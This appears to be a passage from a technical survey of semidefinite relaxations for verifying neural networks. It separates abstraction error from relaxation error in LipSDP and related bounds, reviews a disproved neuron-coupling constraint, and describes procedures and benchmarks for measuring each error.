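A network with two inputs and three ReLUs gives the opposite case. Let the weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 120° apart, with no biases, and let the output be the sum of the ReLUs. Away from the boundaries between regions, one or two neurons are active, and the gradient has length 1. If all three were active, the gradient would be zero, so the true and formal constants are both 1. LipSDP returns $3/(2\sqrt2)\approx1.061$, so the excess is relaxation error.

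LipSDP-Layer also returns 1.061 for this network, but its excess is abstraction error. Sharing one multiplier amounts to replacing the three slope constraints with their sum, which enlarges the abstracted set. The S-procedure is lossless for a single constraint, so the value 1.061 is attained on this larger set.

For one hidden layer and a single output, Wang and colleagues prove that the relaxation error is limited. They write each slope as $(1+t_i)/2$ with $t_i=\pm1$, and the SDP replaces these signs with unit vectors. Grothendieck's inequality, a 1956 theorem of functional analysis, limits how much this can raise the maximum. The limit depends on how one measures the input change:

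- With Euclidean length, the certified value is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$ times the formal constant. LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of this relaxation, so the factor applies to it too.
- With the largest change in any coordinate, the factor is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but below 1.783.

For the matrix problems behind these bounds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor, assuming P ≠ NP in the Euclidean case and the stronger unique games conjecture in the other. No fixed factor bounds the abstraction error, since the network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$ has a true constant of 0 and a formal constant of 1.

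Wang and colleagues also compared the values on MNIST networks with one hidden layer, using the output for one class. They computed the formal constant by trying every combination of zeros and ones, which is feasible only for small networks. They took the largest gradient norm among 200,000 sampled inputs as a lower bound on the true constant.

| Input change measured by | Neurons | Sampled lower bound | Formal constant | SDP |
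|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate | 8 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 142.19 |
| Largest coordinate | 16 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 |
| Largest coordinate | 256 | 306.98 | – | 425.04 |
| Euclidean length | 8 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |
| Euclidean length | 16 | 8.795 | 8.799 | 8.801 |
| Euclidean length | 256 | 14.610 | – | 18.590 |

Where the sampled and formal values agree, the true constant equals both, so the amount by which the SDP value exceeds them is relaxation error. This error is between 5% and 6% of the formal constant when size is measured by the largest coordinate, and below 0.1% when it is measured by Euclidean length. Both figures are far below the theorems' bounds.

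For 256 neurons, the table alone doesn't show which error is larger, but the 256 weight rows are very probably linearly independent because an MNIST image has 784 pixels. If they are, the abstraction error is zero and any excess is again relaxation error. The factor of 1.253 then implies that the true Euclidean constant is at least 14.83, slightly above the best sample. This bound is for the constant over all real-valued inputs, and the constant may be smaller over actual images, whose pixels have a limited range.

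In deeper networks, the later layers receive only inputs that the earlier layers can produce, so independent rows no longer guarantee that every combination of slopes occurs. For a network with seven hidden layers of 64 neurons, the SDP gave an upper bound of 8,327 on the Lipschitz constant, while sampling gave a lower bound of 1,131. Wang and colleagues leave open how much of such a gap lies between the true and formal constants, and they give no fixed bound on the relaxation error at this depth.

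Some later variants of LipSDP affect only one of the errors. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) allows a separate slope range for each neuron over a limited input region. Narrower ranges shrink the abstracted set. For the identity network on $[1,2]$, the slopes can only be 1 and 0, which removes the abstraction error. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes faster methods that keep LipSDP's constraints. EP-LipSDP preserves the optimal bound, so neither error changes. ECLipsE-Fast constructs workable multipliers without optimising them fully, so its looser bounds increase the relaxation error.

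### MaxMin and sorting

MaxMin is an activation function that takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. It is a special case of GroupSort, which sorts the pre-activations within groups. Both are popular in networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants, because sorting never increases the distance between two vectors. MaxMin is therefore 1-Lipschitz, meaning its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

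LipSDP does not apply to MaxMin directly, since each output depends on two pre-activations. However, MaxMin can be rewritten with ReLUs:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,x_1-x_2),\qquad \min(x_1,x_2)=x_2-\max(0,x_2-x_1) .$$

In *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) applied LipSDP to this form and obtained $\rho=2$, which gives a Lipschitz bound of $\sqrt2$, while the true constant is 1.

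The whole excess is abstraction error. With free slopes, the matrix that takes input changes to output changes is

$$\begin{bmatrix}s_1&1-s_1\\ s_2&1-s_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

At $s_1=s_2=0$, both outputs equal $x_2$ and the norm is $\sqrt2$, the certified value. The actual slopes cannot both be 0, because the inputs to the two ReLUs are negatives of each other, as in the identity network. Therefore $s_1+s_2=1$, and the norm is 1.

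One extra equation is enough to repair the ReLU version. Let $u=x_1-x_2$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the outputs of the two ReLUs. Then $y_1-y_2=u$, and using this equation for the differences gives

$$\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta\,\mathrm{MaxMin}(x)\|^2=2\,\Delta y_1(\Delta u-\Delta y_1)\ge0 .$$

Pauli and colleagues instead describe sorting without ReLUs. Let $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ be the changes in a group's pre-activations and outputs. Their constraints combine two facts:

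$$\|\Delta w\|^2\le\|\Delta v\|^2,\qquad \sum_i\Delta w_i=\sum_i\Delta v_i .$$

The first fact already gives the answer for a single MaxMin. The benefit comes in a network, where each group has its own multipliers and the SDP can give a better bound than the product of the layer norms. The second fact excludes the point where both outputs equal $x_2$, because their sum would then differ from the sum of the inputs.

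### An invalid coupling between neurons

LipSDP-Network was meant to be the most accurate version. It added this constraint for every pair of neurons:

$$(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j)\big[(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)-(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j)\big]\ge0 .$$

This constraint resembles the slope constraint that DeepSDP uses between neurons, but it uses differences instead of values. DeepSDP's constraint is valid because $(z_i,y_i)$ and $(z_j,y_j)$ lie on the same graph, whereas $(\Delta z_i,\Delta y_i)$ and $(\Delta z_j,\Delta y_j)$ generally lie on different ones. Each lies on a copy of the original graph shifted to put that neuron's starting point at the origin, and the starting points differ between neurons. The original proof shifts the function separately for each neuron and then applies a lemma that requires the same function for all neurons.

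Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the constraint with a two-ReLU counterexample. The first pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1, so the left side of the constraint is $(-1)(0.5+1)=-1.5$.

They also gave a network for which the resulting bound is wrong:

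$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-\tfrac12 .$$

This function resembles a cosine near zero, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. In their parametrisation both neurons have weight −1, so $\Delta z_1=\Delta z_2$. The coupling then becomes $-(\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2)^2\ge0$, which forces the two neurons' outputs to change equally and the network's output to stay constant. LipSDP-Network therefore certifies every positive number as a bound on the Lipschitz constant. With diagonal $T$, LipSDP returns 1, which is a valid bound.

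The abstracted set with the coupling omits real pairs of runs. Its abstracted value is 0, so the formula for abstraction error gives −0.93. The true, abstracted and certified values are guaranteed to be in order only if every constraint is valid, so we must check validity before comparing errors. Otherwise an invalid constraint looks like an improvement. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds almost coincided with $\|W^\ell\cdots W^0\|$, which they treated as a lower bound on the true constant. Setting every slope to 1 gives this norm, so it is a lower bound on the formal constant but not always on the true one. The norm is 2 for the identity network and 0 for the tanh network, where it equals the limit of the invalid bounds. Their main comparison with other methods used only LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, which are valid.

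Vahedi Noori and colleagues later found a valid coupling:

$$(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)^2+2\,\Delta y_i\,\Delta y_j\ge0 .$$

If $\Delta z_i$ and $\Delta z_j$ have the same sign, the output changes also have the same sign, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, slope restriction gives $\Delta y_i\Delta y_j\ge\Delta z_i\Delta z_j$, so the left side is at least $\Delta z_i^2+\Delta z_j^2$. The proof uses only the slope constraints already in LipSDP, so the coupling is redundant and can reduce only relaxation error.

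The same is true of any quadratic constraint on differences that holds for all pairs of pre-activation vectors of a ReLU layer. Every combination of pre-activation changes and slopes occurs for some such pair, so the constraint must hold on the whole abstracted set. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived the complete list of these constraints and found examples in which it gives tighter bounds than LipSDP, but no bound from the list can fall below the formal constant.

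*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still states the original LipSDP theorem with the multiplier set from the disproved lemma, whereas *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) explicitly restricts $T$ to diagonal matrices.

### Exact constants beside SDP bounds

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computed exact Lipschitz constants for small networks trained on tabular data. The algorithm divides the input space into regions until the network is linear on each region that could contain the maximum. The table compares the results with SDP bounds. For the ReLU bounds, Splittgerber ran the original LipSDP software, by default in its LipSDP-Network version. The MaxMin bounds use the valid constraints for sorting.

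| Data and hidden layers | Activation | SDP constraints | True constant | SDP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality, 12–12 | ReLU | LipSDP-Neuron | 1.74 | 1.84 |
| Wine quality, 12–12 | ReLU | LipSDP-Network | 1.74 | 1.30 |
| Bike sharing, 20–16–8 | ReLU | LipSDP-Network | 10,802 | 5,895 |
| Abalone, 16–16 | ReLU | LipSDP-Network | 11.21 | 11.22 |
| Wine quality, 12–12 | MaxMin | sorting | 2.79 | 2.87 |
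| Wine quality, 24–24 | MaxMin | sorting | 4.23 | 4.70 |
| Abalone, 16–16 | MaxMin | sorting | 4.487 | 8.827 |

Two of the LipSDP-Network values are below the true constant. Splittgerber calls the value of 1.30 implausible, and the invalid coupling can explain both low values. The close agreement on the abalone ReLU network isn't evidence of accuracy, because the coupling may have lowered a looser valid bound to near the true constant.

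The valid bounds exceed the true Lipschitz constant by 3% to 11% on the wine networks and by 97% on the abalone MaxMin network. These gaps combine abstraction error and relaxation error. Separating the two would require the largest Lipschitz constant that the quadratic constraints permit, which Splittgerber did not compute.

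## How can the two errors be measured on a given network?

Dividing Splittgerber's gaps into abstraction error and relaxation error requires a third number, the abstracted value. To measure both errors, one fixes the network, the input set, the objective and the list of quadratic constraints, solves three optimisation problems, and takes the differences between their optimal values.

### The true value

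For a ReLU network, mixed-integer programming assigns a binary variable to each neuron whose pre-activation can change sign. The variable sets the neuron to active or inactive, and once every variable is fixed, the network is linear. The solver searches over the combinations, keeping the best run found so far and an upper bound on all the others, until the best run's value and the bound are within a set tolerance of each other. Brown and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for this.

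No choice of binary values makes a tanh network linear, so one bounds the true value from below and above. Running the network on any permitted input gives a lower bound, and an attack searches for inputs that raise it. For the upper bound one can use GenBaB, a verifier introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Like α-CROWN, it bounds the output by enclosing each activation function between two lines. If the bound is too weak, GenBaB splits one neuron's pre-activation interval in two and draws new lines on each part, where the function bends less. It computes good splitting points in advance by minimising the area between the lines, and picks the neuron by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound.

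Such a verifier decides whether the output stays below a threshold, so finding the maximum output requires bisection. A proof makes the threshold the new upper bound, and a counterexample gives a new lower bound. Eight conclusive queries shrink an interval of width 2 to less than 0.01, but a query that times out leaves the interval unchanged.

Timeouts are common on smooth networks. Shi and colleagues tested tanh networks for the image dataset CIFAR-10 on 100 problems each, chosen because neither an attack nor basic bound propagation could settle them. With 300 seconds per problem, GenBaB proved 49 on a network with four layers of 100 neurons and 10 on one with six layers. Without branching, the counts were 25 and 6.

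GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that adds branching to α-CROWN. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier took first place. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming.

### The abstracted value

If the constraints describe the activation functions and the input set exactly, the abstracted value equals the true value and does not need to be computed separately. Otherwise, computing it means maximising the objective over the abstracted set, which is a nonconvex quadratic program. A global solver divides the ranges of the variables into pieces and, on each piece, encloses every product of variables in linear inequalities. It returns a point in the abstracted set and an upper bound on the maximum. The objective value at that point and the upper bound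 again converge.

Sector constraints allow a shortcut. The inequality $(y-\alpha z)(y-\beta z)\le0$ holds exactly when

$$z\ge0,\ \ \alpha z\le y\le\beta z\qquad\text{or}\qquad z\le0,\ \ \beta z\le y\le\alpha z .$$

One binary variable per neuron can select the case, and everything else is linear if the input set is a box. The abstracted value of a tanh network described by sectors is therefore the optimum of a mixed-integer linear program, which is about as large as the program for the true value of a ReLU network of the same shape. The same method works for sectors with their apex elsewhere on the graph. It also works for slope constraints between neurons, but with one binary variable per pair. The curved constraints that Khalife and colleagues fitted to tanh require the general quadratic solver.

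### The subtraction on one tanh neuron

The third number, the certified value, comes from the SDP. For a single neuron, we can check all three by hand. Let $y=\tanh(x)$ with $-1\le x\le2$, and maximise $\tfrac23x-2y$, the objective of example A. The true maximum is 0.857, at $x=-1$. The table compares three descriptions, each including the interval constraint $(x+1)(2-x)\ge0$.

| Description of tanh | True | Abstracted | Certified | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
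|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector $[0,1]$ and $1-y^2\ge0$ | 0.857 | 1.333 | 1.417 | 0.477 | 0.083 |
| Sector $[0.482,1]$ and $1-y^2\ge0$ | 0.857 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.477 | 0 |
| Sector $[0.482,1]$ and $-0.762\le y\le0.964$ | 0.857 | 1.015 | 1.015 | 0.159 | 0 |

In the first row, the two cases of the sector give two linear programs, with optima at $(2,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, both with the value $\tfrac43$. The certificate from example A proves a bound of $\tfrac{17}{12}$. The averaged moment matrix that ruled out a smaller bound there also satisfies $1-y^2\ge0$, because its average of $y^2$ is 0.94.

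The second row uses the sector fitted to $[-1,2]$. This sector excludes $(2,0)$ but not $(-1,-1)$, so the abstracted value stays the same, and the SDP value now equals it. The last row replaces $1-y^2\ge0$ with the output bounds from interval arithmetic, written as $(y+0.762)(0.964-y)\ge0$. These bounds exclude $(-1,-1)$, and the best permitted point becomes $(-0.762,-0.762)$.

### Approaching the abstracted value with stronger relaxations

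If the program for the abstracted value is too hard to solve, one can keep the description fixed and strengthen the relaxation. Every sound relaxation of the same constraints gives an upper bound on the abstracted value, and two methods can bring this bound arbitrarily close to that value.

The sum-of-squares hierarchy, also called the Lasserre hierarchy, allows polynomials as multipliers. Write the description as $g_1\ge0,\dots,g_m\ge0$, with each equation as two inequalities, and let $F$ be the objective. Level $k$ finds the smallest $d$ for which

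$$d-F=\sigma_0+\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,g_i ,$$

where every $\sigma_i$ is a sum of squares of polynomials and no term has a degree above $2k$. At level 1, the multipliers of quadratic constraints are nonnegative numbers, which gives DeepSDP.

The bounds converge under a compactness condition. *Axiomatic Positivstellensätze for Function Algebras over Ordered Fields* (Kim, Gehret and colleagues, 2026) reviews two classical versions. Schmüdgen's theorem needs only a closed and bounded set but also uses products of the constraints. Putinar's theorem covers the form above, without products, and needs the Archimedean condition, which requires the constraints to yield a proof of this form that the variables stay within some ball. A neural network's description can easily be made to meet this condition by including $(x_i-l_i)(u_i-x_i)\ge0$ for every input and every neuron's output. Adding these inequalities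 shows that a constant minus the squared distance from the centre of a box is nonnegative, so the variables stay within a ball.

The hierarchy's bounds converge to the abstracted value $p_{\rm abs}$. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the polynomial $p_{\rm abs}+\varepsilon-F$ is positive on the abstracted set, so some level certifies $p_{\rm abs}+\varepsilon$. But no level can certify a bound below $p_{\rm abs}$, because each certificate also holds at the spurious points. In the first row of the table, the hierarchy can remove the relaxation error of 0.083 but none of the abstraction error of 0.477.

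For 100 variables, the main matrix grows from 101 rows at level 1 to 5,151 at level 2 and 176,851 at level 3. Newton and Papachristodoulou reduce the computation with a chordal decomposition. They leave out the slope constraints to make this decomposition possible, so their bounds approach the abstracted value of the description without those constraints.

The other method is branch and bound, which Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio combined with an SDP for ReLU networks in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (2023). A moment matrix can satisfy a constraint $q(v)\le0$ on average while the average point $\bar v$ violates it, but only if the matrix of $q$ has a negative eigenvalue. Lan and colleagues show that the matrix of each ReLU equation has at most one negative eigenvalue. Let $w$ be the corresponding eigenvector, let $t=w^\top\bar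 v$, and let $s$ be the average of $(w^\top v)^2$. Then $s\ge t^2$, and if $s=t^2$ for every neuron, $\bar v$ satisfies all the constraints and the relaxation error is zero.

To push $s$ towards $t^2$, the method computes an interval $[l,u]$ that contains $w^\top v$ and adds the chord of the parabola,

$$s\le(l+u)\,t-lu ,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad s-t^2\le(t-l)(u-t)\le\tfrac14(u-l)^2 .$$

It then halves the interval with the largest violation and solves an SDP on each half, which divides the last bound by four. In principle, repeating this closes the relaxation gap. Since the ReLU description is exact, the limit is also the true value. The same argument applies to sector constraints, but the limit there is only the abstracted value.

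The tanh neuron illustrates the difference. With the sector $[0,1]$, splitting the input interval at 0 gives two SDPs, and both return exactly $\tfrac43$. Further splits don't change the result if the sector stays the same. Splitting at $-\tfrac12$ as well and fitting a new sector on each piece lowers the largest abstracted value to 1.182, and finer pieces bring it down towards the true value, 0.857. Branching that refits the activation description, as GenBaB's does, therefore removes abstraction error too, and its result no longer bounds the original abstracted value.

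Lan and colleagues stop as soon as the bound proves an image safe, whereas a measurement has to continue until the upper bound meets the value of an actual point. Even their shorter runs averaged 1,379 seconds of solver time per image on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, up from 1,034 without branching and the added chords. These two additions raised the number of certified images from 75 to 80 out of 100 on that network, and from 35 to 47 on a network with eight hidden layers. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio had raised the same two counts to 90 and 70 in 2022 by adding products of inequalities, so it makes sense to add redundant constraints before branching.

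### Intervals for the errors

On larger networks, some of the three computations will stop early and leave only bounds. Suppose that

$$L_t\le p_{\rm true}\le U_t,\qquad L_a\le p_{\rm abs}\le U_a ,$$

and that the SDP has given $p_{\rm cert}$. Subtracting the extremes gives

$$\max(0,\,L_a-U_t)\ \le\ \text{abstraction error}\ \le\ U_a-L_t ,$$

$$\max(0,\,p_{\rm cert}-U_a)\ \le\ \text{relaxation error}\ \le\ p_{\rm cert}-L_a .$$

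The order of the three values gives initial bounds on $p_{\rm abs}$ without any computation, so $L_a$ can be at least $L_t$ and $U_a$ can be at most $p_{\rm cert}$.

In an invented example, an attack reaches 2.0, a verifier proves an upper bound of 2.3, and the SDP returns 4.0. A local search finds a point in the abstracted set with value 3.1, and a stronger relaxation of the same constraints returns 3.6.

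| Computations so far | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, verifier and SDP | 0 to 2.0 | 0 to 2.0 |
| The same and the local search | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0 to 0.9 |
| The same and the stronger relaxation | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The true and certified values alone don't determine how the gap divides between abstraction error and relaxation error. A single suitable point of the abstracted set shows that the abstraction error is at least 0.8, and finding one doesn't require a global solver. The two errors must add up to the total gap, which here lies between 1.7 and 2.0, so bounds on one also constrain the other. The most favourable case is a rank-one solution of the SDP, where $L_a$ equals $p_{\rm cert}$ and the relaxation error is zero.

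### What an ablation measures

Most papers instead use an ablation, which means changing one ingredient and solving the SDP again. This doesn't require the true value or the abstracted value, but it measures only the change in the sum of the two errors.

The certified value for the tanh neuron falls from 1.417 to 1.333 and then to 1.015. Both steps tighten the description of tanh, but the first improvement comes entirely from lower relaxation error and the second entirely from lower abstraction error. The comparison of tanh descriptions by Khalife and colleagues has the same ambiguity about which error fell.

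The redundancy test shows that some ablations isolate the relaxation error. The table lists common changes. "Either" in the table means that one or both errors may change.

| Change | ReLU, exact description | Tanh, sector description |
|---|---|---|
| Add products of existing inequalities | Relaxation | Relaxation |
| Raise the hierarchy level, or branch with fixed constraints | Relaxation | Relaxation |
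| Add slope constraints between neurons | Relaxation | Either |
| Tighten the neuron bounds | Relaxation | Either |
| Use one multiplier for all sector constraints | Relaxation | Either |

In the last row, as in LipSDP-Layer, a shared multiplier keeps only the sum of the constraints. This normally enlarges the abstracted set, but for ReLU it does not, provided that $y_i\ge0$ and $y_i\ge z_i$ remain. These inequalities make every product $y_i(y_i-z_i)$ nonnegative, so if the sum is at most zero, each product is zero.

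No entry in the table isolates the abstraction error. Isolating it requires the relaxation error to be the same before and after the change. The practical way to show this is to verify that both SDPs are exact for their own descriptions, for example with the rank-one test.

An ablation also cannot show how much error remains. If a constraint lowers the bound by 10, the new bound may be exact or still 100 too high. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every version of their SDP with the true value, not just with the other versions.

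### Tolerances, neuron bounds and averages

Solvers satisfy constraints only approximately, and quadratic constraints can magnify the inaccuracy. Suppose a solver accepts $y(y-z)\le\tau$ in place of $y(y-z)\le0$. This tolerance enlarges the abstracted set, since a ReLU neuron with $z=0$ may then output $\sqrt\tau$ instead of 0. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ thus permits an output of 0.001, which later layers may amplify.

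The competition organisers dealt with a similar problem in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification, so a safe instance could be counted as unsafe. Under the new rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers check the input against the original specification with no tolerance and rerun the network on it to get the output. The same precaution gives a reliable lower bound on the true value. For the abstracted value, one can repair the solver's point layer by layer, recomputing each pre-activation from the previous layer. If a neuron's output then falls outside the range that the constraints permit, one moves it to the nearest permitted value. When each constraint involves only a single neuron, the repaired point lies in the abstracted set, up to rounding.

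The certified value needs a correction as well. Suppose that the returned multipliers have the right signs but that the matrix in DeepSDP's inequality has a small positive eigenvalue, at most $\varepsilon$. If every $v$ in the abstracted set has length at most $R$, the soundness proof gives

$$2\,(F-d)\le v^\top\big(M_{\rm in}+M_{\rm mid}+M_{\rm out}\big)v\le\varepsilon R^2 ,$$

so $d+\tfrac12\varepsilon R^2$ is a valid bound. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and $R^2=1{,}000$, the correction is 0.005. A measured relaxation error below that size means little.

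The second and third problems must use the same precomputed neuron bounds. In a tanh network, these bounds determine the sectors, so they are part of the description. If the program for the abstracted value used tighter intervals than the SDP, the difference between the results would mix the two errors. A global solver may still tighten intervals internally, because it derives the new ones from the constraints and removes no points from the abstracted set. Intervals that α-CROWN computes from the real tanh function can exclude such points. If the constraints describe the ReLUs exactly, any valid bounds will work.

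For each objective, the two errors add up to the gap, so their averages over several objectives add up to the average gap. Percentages do not add up in this way if the objectives have different scales. When Khalife and colleagues report the width of an output interval, the excess width is the sum of the gaps for two objectives, $y$ and $-y$.

For a classifier, the verdict depends on the worst of the wrong classes, but taking the maximum over classes can hide the errors in each. Suppose the true, abstracted and certified values are 1, 1 and 3 for one class and 0, 2 and 2 for another. The maxima are 1, 2 and 3, which suggests that the abstraction and relaxation errors are equal. But the first class has only relaxation error and the second has only abstraction error, and the two errors call for different remedies. Leaving out problems that timed out would bias an average towards easy cases,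 so it is better to average the lower and upper ends of the error intervals over all the problems.

### How far each step scales

Verifiers for the true value handle the largest networks, and the benchmark networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 to 138 million parameters. But these tools check whether the true value passes a threshold, so they can stop once a bound crosses it, while measuring the value requires the upper and lower bounds to meet. Most of the benchmark networks also use ReLU, and smooth activation functions are much harder to handle, as shown by the results for tanh networks with a few hundred neurons.

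Computing the abstracted value is likely to be the bottleneck. With sector constraints, this is as hard in the worst case as exact ReLU verification. The fast verifiers are built around actual activation functions and do not accept arbitrary quadratic constraints, so a user needs either general-purpose solvers or the hierarchy, whose higher levels scale poorly, as Brown and colleagues note.

According to Lan and colleagues, one step of an interior-point solver for the SDP takes on the order of $n^3m+n^2m^2+m^3$ operations, where $n$ is the number of rows of the matrix and $m$ is the number of equality constraints after conversion to standard form. This grows like $n^4$ if $m$ is proportional to $n$, and like $n^6$ with slope constraints for all pairs of neurons. The largest tanh networks that Khalife and colleagues tested had 384 neurons and took about six minutes with the fitted constraints.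 Faster algorithms and special hardware can handle larger networks, but *SDP-CROWN* puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons.

The method in *SDP-CROWN* goes beyond this limit for ReLU networks when the input changes have a bounded Euclidean length. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball of permitted inputs in a box, whose corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The new method uses an SDP to derive linear bounds that are valid on the ball itself. For a ball of radius $\rho$ centred at zero and a lower bound with slopes $g_i$ from bound propagation, the constant term improves from

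$$-\rho\sum_i|\min(g_i,0)|\qquad\text{to}\qquad-\rho\,\Big(\sum_i\min(g_i,0)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

which can be smaller in size by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$. The formula has only one additional parameter per layer, where a full SDP has a matrix of them.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, the method certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and an attack put the upper limit for any verifier at 72.5%. But on the small MNIST network where the full SDP certified 53%, the method certified only 32.5%.

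*SDP-CROWN* combines linear bounds from layer to layer into a single bound, without separating the two errors. This bound is not the optimum of an SDP over a fixed list of constraints for the whole network, but the measurement procedure can use it as an upper bound on the true value of a large ReLU network.

None of the experiments on tanh or sigmoid networks described so far includes all three values. The closest example is Wang and colleagues' table of Lipschitz constants for ReLU networks, which lists a sampled lower bound, the formal constant and the SDP value side by side. With sector constraints, the same comparison should be feasible for a tanh network with a few dozen neurons, since computing the abstracted value then requires only a few dozen binary variables.
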